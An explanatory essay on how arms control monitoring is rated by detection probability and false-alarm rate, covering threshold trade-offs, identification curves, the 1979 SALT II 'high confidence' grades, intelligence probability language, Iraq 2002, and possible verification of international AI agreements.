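# Rating arms control verification by detection probability and false-alarm rate, with applications to AI agreements

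## What does a monitoring system decide, and how can it be wrong?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. The parties are usually rivals, so each wants to be able to check whether the others comply. Since the late 1950s, negotiators have designed many of these agreements to be monitored, at first mostly by satellites and other remote sensors, and later also through data exchanges and inspections on each other's territory. Any of these methods can miss a violation or raise an alarm about a state that has done nothing wrong.

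The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when a stated violation has occurred. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the state has complied. Governments have often quoted the detection probability without the false-alarm rate, sometimes through a phrase such as "high confidence". A reader who has only the detection probability cannot tell whether a system is good or just raises alarms too often.

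### From a reading to a response

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what a state is doing. Verification means judging, from monitoring and any other evidence, whether the state is complying with an agreement. Many writers use "verification" for both. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, defines verification as a process that runs from gathering information to judging compliance, with monitoring as the means of gathering the information. The narrower usage is useful because monitoring and judging compliance go wrong in different ways, and different people often do them.

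In Washington, the split is between departments. The State Department must give the Senate a formal verification assessment of any treaty the president submits, and the intelligence agencies usually add an assessment of how well they can monitor it. DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, described this arrangement in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). She also recalled a case in which the facts were known but the judgement was still disputed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. When missiles of one banned Soviet type, the SS-23, later turned up in Eastern Europe, the argument turned to who "possessed" them, which sharper satellite images would not have settled.

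SIPRI's *Verification*, a chapter from a mid-1980s book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the steps between raw data and a government's reaction. An instrument gathers data, technicians turn the data into usable form, and analysts interpret the result. Someone must then identify the event as a violation or not, which usually takes evidence from more than one source. The result is usually a probability at best. Officials then evaluate how much the possible violation matters, a step that the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress, describes as "political, rather than technical".

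The last step is choosing a response, which SIPRI does not count as part of verification. A government may ignore the incident to protect an intelligence source, ask quietly for an explanation, accuse the other side in public or leave the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought that the United States would do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. They may have been right, but their concern was about response, and no rating of the monitoring could have addressed it.

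### One sensor, four outcomes

Suppose that two states agree to stop making a banned component, and that one of them has a factory which used to make it. A sensor outside the fence takes one reading a day of the heat leaving the building, on a scale from 0 to 100. While the factory complies, the readings cluster around 40. When it makes the component, they cluster around 58. Both clusters are wide and they overlap. A cold morning can push an innocent reading up to 55, and a slow shift can leave a guilty one at 45. (The numbers are invented. They assume that each cluster follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.)

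Whoever runs the sensor has to pick a threshold, the strength of evidence at which an alarm goes off. This is all that the system itself can be said to decide: whether a reading lies above the line or below it. An alarm is a result strong enough to count as a sign of violation under the rule in use. It may lead to a query, an inspection or an accusation, depending on what people do with it. With the threshold at 50, the four possible outcomes look like this:

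| What the factory is doing | Alarm (reading above 50) | No alarm (reading of 50 or below) |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the agreement | Detection: 79 in 100 | Miss: 21 in 100 |
| Complying with it | False alarm: 16 in 100 | Correct silence: 84 in 100 |

The top row gives the detection probability, 79%, and the remaining 21% is the chance of a miss. The bottom row gives the false-alarm rate, 16%. Neither row can be worked out from the other, because the top row covers only days of cheating and the bottom row only days of compliance. The table also doesn't show what share of alarms are true, because that also depends on how common cheating is.

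A detection probability applies to a particular violation. A factory making the component on three shifts would give off more heat than one making it one day a week, so the sensor would catch it more often. The 79% means little unless we know what the factory is assumed to be doing. Parties to an agreement therefore need some idea of the significant violation, the smallest one they consider important enough to need detecting in time.

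The false-alarm rate needs a unit too, because 16% may sound tolerable without one. This sensor takes a reading every day, so a rate of 16% per reading means that a factory that never cheats will set it off more than once a week, or nearly 60 times a year.

### Moving the threshold

If 60 false alarms a year are too many, the threshold can be raised. A threshold of 60 cuts the false-alarm rate to about 2%, or roughly eight alarms a year from a compliant factory, but it also cuts the detection probability to 42%, so the sensor misses cheating on most of the days it occurs. Lowering the threshold to 45 raises the detection probability to 90%, which some officials would call high confidence, but the sensor then also goes off on 31% of the days when nothing is wrong. A threshold of zero would catch practically every violation, but it would be useless because the sensor would also go off on practically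 every other day.

All of these cases use the same sensor and differ only in the rule, and every change to the rule that reduces one error increases the other. The standard name for a graph of detection probability against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, though "identification curve" is a plainer label. SIPRI calls the trade-off unavoidable and gives the example of eavesdropping on communications, where analysts search for certain key words or pairs of sender and receiver. A short, specific list makes relevant messages easier to spot, but the search may miss something vital in the huge volume of messages it passes over.

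A monitoring system can use a low threshold at the sensor and leave analysts to weed out innocent events later. This retains more of the true violations, but SIPRI warns that false alarms become more technically demanding and time-consuming to filter out the further they get through the system. A government can also ask the other side what happened, which SIPRI regarded as an excellent method that states used far too seldom.

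Reducing the overlap between the clusters would reduce both errors at once. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, another chapter of the same book, lists cloud, seismic noise and bookkeeping errors among the things that blur a measurement. Better instruments help with some of these, and so does cooperation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, required European states to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, so that an exercise would look less like preparation for an attack. If the factory's owners agreed to report the days when they turned up the heating, the monitors could correct those readings, and fewer innocent days would cross any given threshold.

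A determined violator can use camouflage, falsified records or, in the factory's case, a layer of insulation to bring its readings down towards those of an honest site. This lowers the detection probability but leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, because an honest factory has no reason to add insulation to fool the sensor. Any claimed detection probability therefore depends on an assumption about how hard the other side is trying to hide.

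### What the errors cost

A miss can leave a state exposed to a threat that it believes it has removed. DeSutter argued that a government that thinks an agreement has dealt with a danger is unlikely to develop other tools against it, and that a rival that expects to get away with cheating has more reason to try. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that a violator may use a clean verification record as proof of good behaviour. Even a correct alarm may come too late for any useful response if the other side has already finished its new weapons.

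False alarms can also do serious political damage, because a government that treats one as real may accuse a complying partner, build up its own forces in response or abandon a working agreement. Even when no dispute follows, someone has to investigate each alarm. With the threshold at 45, inspectors who followed up every alarm would visit the innocent factory more than 110 times a year.

In practice they would stop going. People who have answered a hundred false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next one or explain it away, even if it is real. A high false-alarm rate can therefore lead to a high miss rate, even though the sensor's rated detection probability is still 90%.

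The sensor's data cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting for one extra detection. That depends on how dangerous the violation would be, how much the agreement is worth to both sides, and what happens after an alarm. A threshold that is sensible when an alarm leads to a confidential query may be reckless when it leads to a public accusation.

### Who watches, and under which agreements

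Much of the monitoring in nuclear arms control relies on national technical means, which are the satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors that a state itself operates to monitor another state. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, since they also supply ordinary intelligence. Treaties have added protection for these systems. In the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to hide forces from them. The agreements left the term vague. According to SIPRI, American negotiators later explained that the Soviet Union would not openly accept American listening posts in third countries as legitimate, while the United States would not accept any definition that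 excluded them.

International organisations can inspect sites in person, which satellites cannot do. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that these organisations' inspectors can enter a site to check what a government has declared, or to test an allegation of secret cheating, because states see the organisations as legitimate. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) identifies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization as the two most relevant such bodies in the nuclear field.

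Most of the practical experience with the two error rates comes from four arrangements. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 and the US Senate never approved, limited the number and some characteristics of their long-range nuclear weapons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the same two states signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, though it has not entered into force. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to check whether states are keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

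SALT II provides a real case similar to the factory example. The treaty barred either side from changing the throw-weight of an existing missile, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5%. SIPRI thought the techniques of the time might establish a change of that size with about 50% confidence. That figure describes the precision of the measurement, and an analyst with such a reading could have done little better than guess whether the change exceeded the limit.

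### Is there an AI agreement to verify?

An agreement on advanced AI might set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which some rule applies to a model. Monitoring would then have to cover both declared data centres and any undeclared ones. An agreement might instead forbid particular uses. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.

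As of early December 2026, no agreement appears to provide for international verification of AI development. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither measure includes verification or enforcement and declines to call them arms control. President Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Four days after that report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to create a framework with independent oversight by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

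Research is somewhat ahead of diplomacy. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad AI commitments into concrete claims that each could check. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and judge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

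## What has "high confidence" meant in government verification assessments?

In July 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that when US intelligence agencies rated their own monitoring, "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100% chance of detecting a violation that had occurred. President Carter had sent SALT II to the Senate in June, and senators wanted to know whether the United States could tell if the Soviet Union was cheating. American officials still use the phrase "high confidence", but no longer with that meaning.

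### The scale Brown described

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives figures for three of the five grades. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a Congressional Research Service paper, names all five and cites the same testimony but gives no figures.

| Grade | Chance of detecting a violation |
|---|---|
| High | 90 to 100% |
| High-moderate | Upper part of the range from 50 to 90% |
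| Moderate | Lower part of the range from 50 to 90% |
| Low | 10 to 50% |
| Very low | 0 to 10% |

The entries for the two middle grades are inferred from the other three grades, which cover everything except 50 to 90%. Neither author gives the boundary between the middle two, so "moderate" could have meant a detection probability barely above 50% or well above it.

The bands are uneven. "High" covers detection probabilities from 90% to 100%, while "low" covers those up to 50%. A 50% chance of detection might be enough to deter a cautious government, and SIPRI mentions 30% as a figure that might deter a secret nuclear test. Monitoring rated "low confidence" may therefore still be useful, though the label suggests otherwise. O'Neill's own objection was that any rating of this kind ignores the false-alarm rate.

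A grade also depends on what counts as one violation. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University, considered a secret programme to build a new type of missile or bomber. It would have to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Suppose the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage. The chance that all four would escape notice is then 0.5 multiplied by itself four times, or about 6%. A system on the border between "low" and "moderate" for any single stage would earn "high" for the programme as a whole, with a detection probability of 94%. (The paper put the real chance per stage well above one half.)

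Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if success in hiding one stage doesn't affect the chance of hiding the others. That is doubtful, because a state that can conceal a factory can probably also conceal the trucks that leave it. Adding checks also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of the four checks had the 16% false-alarm rate of the factory sensor with its threshold at 50, a compliant state would set off at least one of them about half the time.

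### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (October 1979) is a few public pages drawn from a much longer classified report. The committee judged that the United States could monitor most of the SALT II treaty's counting rules, such as limits on the number of launchers, with high or high-moderate confidence. It called monitoring limits on the qualities of weapons "a far more difficult task", but rated confidence for most of them between high and moderate. It gave a low rating to some provisions, which the published findings do not name.

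The difference between the two kinds of limit comes from how each was monitored. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards, and analysts could count what the photographs showed. To learn how much a missile could carry, analysts had to track its test flights by radar and intercept the radio signals it sent back to its designers. The designers could encode those signals.

The committee explained in a footnote that its grades referred to monitoring uncertainties, expressed as quantitative measures or probabilities of detection, and did not indicate how much those uncertainties mattered militarily. A "low" on a minor provision could therefore be less worrying than a "high-moderate" on a vital one.

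The footnote also shows that the same grades covered two quantities. They could refer to a detection probability or to a measure of how closely analysts can estimate something, such as the margin of error on a missile's size. Senator Humphrey, a Republican who opposed SALT II, wrote in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that American estimates of the volume of Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10%, while the treaty allowed new missiles to grow by only 5%. The senator asked how anyone could verify a 5% change from a baseline known only to within 10%. The question is fair, though part of the error would cancel if analysts had mismeasured the old and new missiles in the same way. To get a detection probability from a margin of error, someone must also set a threshold.

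The grades for the counting rules also held only "under current Soviet practices". The committee warned that the Soviet Union could lower them by changing those practices, in some cases without breaking the treaty. American capabilities could change too. The United States had just lost its listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there, and The New York Times reported in April 1979 that Brown expected it to take about a year to regain enough capability to verify SALT II adequately.

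Judging the treaty verifiable did not necessarily lead a senator to support it. Barry Goldwater, the committee's vice chairman, had reviewed a 14-volume committee study of verification. According to Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, he found the treaty adequately verifiable but still intended to vote against it.

### How much is enough: "adequate" and "effective"

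President Nixon told the American SALT negotiators to seek an agreement that was "adequately verifiable", and from 1977 American law required "adequate verification" of arms control agreements. According to SIPRI, the House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" less ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if the United States would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough to respond to it.

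Brown defended this standard by arguing that a cheater would face a "double bind": cheating on a scale small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and cheating on a scale large enough to matter would be discovered in time. The Mershon Center paper defined adequacy a little differently, as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. A 40% chance of discovery might meet the paper's definition by deterring a nervous government, but it would not meet Brown's, because if that government cheated anyway, the United States would have no warning 60% of the time.

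Neither definition specifies a grade on Brown's scale. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that adequacy depended on how hostile the parties were, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the other side could respond and what political benefits the treaty offered. On that view, a grade of "moderate" might be adequate for one provision while "high" was inadequate for another.

Critics attacked the claim about timing. Humphrey wrote that the Soviet Union reportedly first flight-tested its SS-19 missile in early 1973, but that American intelligence could not estimate the missile's increased size confidently enough to raise the matter until early 1975. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which was far less hostile to the treaty, also listed the SS-19 as an unwelcome surprise, because the Soviets had evaded a safeguard the United States thought it had secured by fitting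 a much larger missile into a slightly enlarged silo. Two years may still have been soon enough to respond, since major weapons programmes took about a decade. But the case shows that it can take years after seeing a missile fly to determine whether it breaks a limit.

Others disliked the word "adequate". One senator asked Brown whether Mrs Brown would be content to hear that her husband had been "adequately faithful". SIPRI replied that the senator had confused a standard for behaviour with a standard for monitoring it, and that a marriage starts from trust, which the two superpowers lacked.

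The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) described this as a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, the administration's first arms control director, kept the aim of detecting real threats in time and added that of making ambiguous situations less likely. Many who favoured the stricter approach thought even minor violations mattered, because a government that tolerated them would find it hard to insist on compliance in larger matters.

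That is a serious argument, but SIPRI pointed out that a monitoring system that must catch every small breach has to look more closely at everything, which inevitably raises the false-alarm rate. SIPRI concluded that only a standard based on militarily significant violations could keep a verification system working. It also thought that the two camps were really arguing about military doctrine, since whether people could ignore small violations depended on whether they thought a slight edge in weapons had practical value. The monitoring evidence did little to settle this. In SIPRI's account, three administrations gave Soviet compliance with SALT excellent reports, and the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

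The term "effective" remained in use after the Cold War. In The Foreign Service Journal, DeSutter, the former State Department official, set three conditions for calling an agreement "effectively verifiable." American and allied capabilities to detect and confirm cheating had to exceed the other side's ability to thwart them. The treaty had to meet American needs given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation. Remedies had to be able to reverse the damage in time. None of these conditions concerns how often the United States would accuse a state that had complied.

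### Three meanings of confidence

Brown's scale graded a monitoring system's detection probability in advance. Intelligence analysts now generally use "confidence" to grade a judgement after seeing the evidence, based on how good their sources are and how solid the reasoning is. A November 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear programme said that high confidence generally meant high-quality information, or an issue that allowed a solid judgement, and warned that such a judgement could still be wrong. This grade is not a probability. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%.

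Statisticians use the word in another way again. Suppose that a test starts from the assumption that a state is complying and raises an alarm only when the reading would be very surprising on that assumption. A test at the "95% confidence level" is one that raises an alarm in 5% of the cases where the state has complied. The phrase therefore fixes the false-alarm rate, which Brown's scale left out, and gives no information about the detection probability, which was all that Brown's scale measured. (A 95% confidence interval is a related idea: a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses.)

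The heat sensor outside the factory shows how much these meanings can differ. At a threshold of 45, it has a 90% detection probability and a 31% false-alarm rate, which counts as "high confidence" on Brown's scale. Raising the threshold to about 56 cuts the false-alarm rate to 5%. A statistician could then call an alarm significant at the 95% confidence level, but the sensor would detect only 56% of violations, which Brown would have had to call moderate or perhaps high-moderate. An analyst's confidence that the factory was cheating could be high or low at either setting, depending on whether the sensor was working properly and what other sources showed.

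All three uses of "confidence" are legitimate, but a minister who hears "95% confidence" from a laboratory may wrongly take it to mean that only one violation in twenty will go undetected.

### Putting numbers on words

American intelligence agencies have tried more than once to agree on what their words mean. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, described an early failure in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

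A reader of the National Security Agency's in-house newsletter once asked whether "possible" and "probable" should still indicate 20% and 80% confidence. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2005) replied that an earlier style manual had suggested terms for various levels of confidence, but that writers should now use words they were comfortable with and could defend. This left readers without a fixed percentage for each term.

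Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, brought the numbers back. Its 2015 version sets out seven bands:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

These terms describe how probable an event is. The directive treats confidence separately, as how sure the analyst is of the basis for the judgement, and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. An analyst may write that a state has very likely broken a limit and then, in another sentence, report only moderate confidence because the evidence comes from a single source. A senator who learned the vocabulary from Brown in 1979 would misread the second sentence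 as a statement about the probability of detection.

The directive binds intelligence agencies, and other officials may use the same words without its numbers. DeSutter recalled that State Department findings on other countries' compliance could carry a caveat such as "likely violation" or "highly probable violation". Under the directive, "likely" would mean a probability of 55 to 80% and "highly probable" 80 to 95%, but DeSutter attached no figures to either.

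Publishing definitions of probability terms does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which people read sentences from the panel's reports and said what probabilities they conveyed. Even with the official definitions available, readers interpreted the terms as less extreme than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing numbers beside the words reduced these errors.

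*Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers* (Wintle et al., 2019) reports a similar experiment on Directive 203's own terms with 924 people. Without any guidance, readers' interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets after the term. Putting the definitions one click away made no substantial difference. Printing the range beside the term is therefore an easy but partial remedy.

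### A confident false alarm: Iraq in 2002

In 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, on whether Iraq had obeyed. They stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes.

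The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no such stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The agencies had been right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range, but they had raised a false alarm about the weapons that mattered most to the case for war.

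In the estimate, the agencies also stated with high confidence that the United States was not detecting portions of Iraq's weapons programmes. Their confidence in this judgement was high, but the judgement implied that their monitoring had a poor detection probability, which would have rated much lower on Brown's scale. The statement also resembles a saying that SIPRI had mocked in the 1980s, that nobody had ever found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. If analysts expect concealment, finding nothing does little to change their minds.

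The grade was also wrong by the intelligence agencies' later definition of high confidence, because the information was poor. Their belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had been unable to question before the war. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

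The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis would probably have reached much the same wrong conclusion, but with less certainty. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, so suspicion was reasonable. Jervis's view seems right, and it makes the stated confidence level more important, since "we suspect, on thin evidence" might have led to more inspections.

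One error can't show how often high-confidence judgements fail. That would take a tally of many judgements, including the ones that proved correct.

### Should governments use verbal grades at all?

Secrecy is one good reason to publish verbal grades instead of probabilities. If the Senate committee had published a detection probability for each provision of SALT II, it would have shown Soviet planners which limits were safest to break. SIPRI accepted that some secrecy was unavoidable, because verification draws on intelligence sources and because a potential violator may be more cautious if it doesn't know how well others can monitor it. But SIPRI thought governments had gone much too far and left the public to judge verification from leaks and guesswork. Secrecy also doesn't justify withholding figures from officials and legislators with clearance. Nor does it justify leaving the grades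 undefined, since Brown described the American scale in a published hearing.

A better reason for avoiding numbers is that the evidence is too soft to support precise ones. A seismologist can test a detector against thousands of earthquakes, but no one has repeatedly tested whether the CIA can find a hidden missile factory. Saying that analysts would find it with a probability of 87% would be false precision. A range such as "between 50 and 80%" avoids this problem and is more informative than "moderate", which leaves readers to guess the range.

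Numbers also let people check afterwards how good the judgements were. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts to which Canadian intelligence analysts had attached numerical probabilities. The forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Verdicts on secret weapons are harder to score because the truth may never come out, but a government that records only "high" and "moderate" can't score even its forecasts.

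A legislator has one vote on a treaty with dozens of provisions, and little time to study them. Goldwater and Senator Joseph Biden both worked through 14 volumes, but few of their colleagues can have done the same. A grade for each type of limit quickly shows legislators where the monitoring is weak, and a page of percentages might not. A short table that gave a range beside each grade and named the violation it referred to could keep that advantage.

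A table of confidence ratings would also need a column for false alarms. The Senate committee began its 1979 findings by recalling that American intelligence had both underestimated and overestimated Soviet deployments in the past. It mentioned the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist. The committee published no false-alarm rate with any of its grades.

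## Why can a single detection probability mislead?

In 1991, O'Neill, a game theorist at York University in Toronto, argued that any single-number rating is deficient because it omits the false-alarm rate and cannot describe the varying degrees of evidence of cheating.

### Evidence comes in degrees

Officials, and even specialists, talk of "detecting" a violation or "catching" the other side, as if monitoring gave a yes-or-no answer. O'Neill called this "detection-talk". It did little harm while the main treaty in force was the Partial Test Ban of 1963. That treaty allowed nuclear tests only underground, and a violation would have been obvious. Later treaties were harder to monitor. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of various agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that favoured such agreements, answered each charge.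 O'Neill compared the two documents and found that half of the disputes were mainly about facts, such as whether some underground tests had exceeded 150 kilotons. The evidence on these points fell short of proof.

A yes-or-no report from the heat sensor outside the factory leaves out how strong the evidence is. With the threshold at 50, readings of 51 and 75 both count as alarms, and the sensor's rated detection probability is 79% in both cases. An analyst can compare the two readings using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favors neither possibility. For this factory, a reading of 51 has a ratio of 1.4, which is very weak evidence, while a reading of 75 has a ratio of about 108.

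The missing false-alarm rate matters because, as O'Neill pointed out, a government can score perfectly on detection by declaring a violation however weak the evidence is. This policy is like the heat sensor with its threshold at zero, and it would rate as "high confidence" on the 1979 scale. Its alarms have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because an alarm is certain whether or not a violation occurred, so they give the user no information.

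No government would go that far, but an agency that wants a better grade can lower its threshold instead of improving its sensors.

### Systems A and B

Suppose that a treaty's parties must choose between two monitoring systems. Each checks a site and returns either an alarm or no alarm. (The figures are invented.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate per check | 40% | 2% |
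| Grade on the 1979 scale | High | Probably high-moderate |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 2.4 | 40 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks of a complying state | Nearly 100% | 33% |

The 1979 scale ranks A above B. But A is only 2.4 times as likely to raise an alarm when a state is cheating as when it is complying (95% versus 40%), while B is 40 times as likely (80% versus 2%). Over 20 independent checks of a complying state, A will raise eight false alarms on average, and B will most likely raise none.

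A's lead in detection is also easy to overcome. If inspectors run System B twice and count an alarm from either check, the detection probability rises to 96% and the false-alarm rate to about 4%, both better than A's. These figures assume that the two checks err independently. Camouflage that defeats the first check may well defeat the second, which would then add less.

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence of compliance under System A than under System B. It is 12 times as probable from a complying state as from a violating one under System A (60 divided by 5), but only about 5 times as probable under System B (98 divided by 20). A government that mainly wants to rule out a violation might reasonably prefer A. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), an economics paper on how sure people are of their decisions, compares two-signal sources of information by an equivalent pair of ratios.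 Some pairs of sources, including A and B, cannot be ranked this way because each source is better on one ratio. The 1979 scale therefore doesn't simply rank the two systems in the wrong order. Which system is better depends on what the user needs, and the scale omits the figures needed to decide.

### Drawing the identification curve

O'Neill replaced the single number with a graph, the identification curve. Seismologists already had this curve because Ericsson (1970), in *Event identification for test ban control*, had adapted the idea from telecommunications to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes.

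With the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection probability on the vertical, the heat sensor's thresholds of 60, 50 and 45 become the points (2%, 42%), (16%, 79%) and (31%, 90%). The points for all possible thresholds form a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Every such curve runs from (0%, 0%) at the bottom left to (100%, 100%) at the top right. A user reaches the first point by setting the threshold so high that nothing triggers an alarm, and the second by always raising an alarm. Both are possible with any equipment, however good or bad.

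The diagonal line between the two corners represents guesswork. A government that ignored its sensors and made an accusation whenever a coin came up heads would accuse half of the violators and half of the innocent. By biasing the coin, it could reach any other point on the diagonal. A useful system must do better than guessing, so its curve lies above the diagonal. A perfect system's curve would run straight up the left-hand edge and then along the top.

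The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of a reading that only just triggers an alarm there. Suppose the sensor's operator lowers the threshold from 60 to 59. The only new alarms come from readings between 59 and 60, which occur on 3.94% of cheating days and 0.60% of honest days. The curve therefore rises by 3.94 percentage points and moves 0.60 points to the right. Its slope over that step is 3.94 divided by 0.60, or about 6.6, which is also the likelihood ratio of a reading in that range. As the step shrinks, this ratio approaches the slope at a single point and the likelihood ratio of a single reading.

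This gives the operator a price for each extra detection. Near a threshold of 60, one more percentage point of false alarms buys 6.6 points of detection. Between 45 and 44 it buys less than half a point, because such readings are more common on honest days. The curve flattens towards the right because a lower threshold lets in weaker evidence. (The ratios of 2.4 and 40 for Systems A and B describe an alarm as a whole. On the graph, each is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the system's point.)

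The curve shows the best that a user can do with the evidence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook by Hardt and Recht, proves the standard result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Among rules that keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen cap, the one with the highest detection probability raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value. For the heat sensor, this is the same as a threshold on the reading, because a hotter reading is always more suspicious. If very cold readings were suspicious too, for example because the owners might have added too much insulation, a simple threshold on heat would no longer achieve the best curve.

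O'Neill liked the curve because it describes the monitoring system, not its user. Two governments with the same system have the same curve, even if only one of them trusts its treaty partner. Each government chooses a point on the curve based on its prior beliefs and its view of the stakes. Ericsson also wanted to separate the system's performance from the political judgment, with seismologists supplying the curve and politicians deciding what they required of it.

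Curves are hard to obtain outside seismology. A seismologist can plot one from the records of past earthquakes and explosions, although O'Neill warned that nobody had tried to hide those explosions, so the curve may overstate how well hidden ones would be detected. For missile limits, where much of the evidence is human judgement, O'Neill thought that the curves might be more useful for thinking clearly than for making real decisions. That seems too modest, because even two or three rough points, each with a range, would give a legislator more information than a grade.

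### When the curves cross

O'Neill defined one system as better than another if, for every rule a user could adopt with the worse system, the better one offers a rule with both more detections and fewer false alarms. Its curve on the graph then lies entirely above and to the left of the other. Such a system is better for every user, cautious or aggressive. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) reviews the theorem behind this, which the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. When there are only two possibilities, such as violation and compliance, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when it can reach every point on the graph that the other can. Under the theorem, the poorer source is then also equivalent to the better one with noise added.

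Each system gives only two signals, so its curve consists of two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to the system's point and another from there to the top right corner. The curves of Systems A and B cross at a false-alarm rate of about 37%. B detects more below that rate, and A detects more above it.

A government that will accept no more than 2% false alarms can detect 80% of violations with B. With A, it would have to act on only one alarm in twenty, chosen at random, and would detect fewer than 5%. Another government that insists on detecting 95% of violations can do so with A, at a false-alarm rate of 40%. With B, it would also have to make accusations in a random three-quarters of the cases where there was no alarm, which would push the false-alarm rate above 75%.

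O'Neill called systems like B "sluggish". They need a lot of evidence before they signal guilt, but their alarms are credible, so they suit an observer who is slow to accuse. "Hair-trigger" systems, like A, perform badly when false alarms must be rare, and suit an aggressive observer who would never require that. To show how a system could become both better and more sluggish, O'Neill imagined a seismic network whose owners gained the right to drill for radioactivity wherever it signalled an explosion. Drilling would remove nearly all false alarms, although the system might still miss some explosions.

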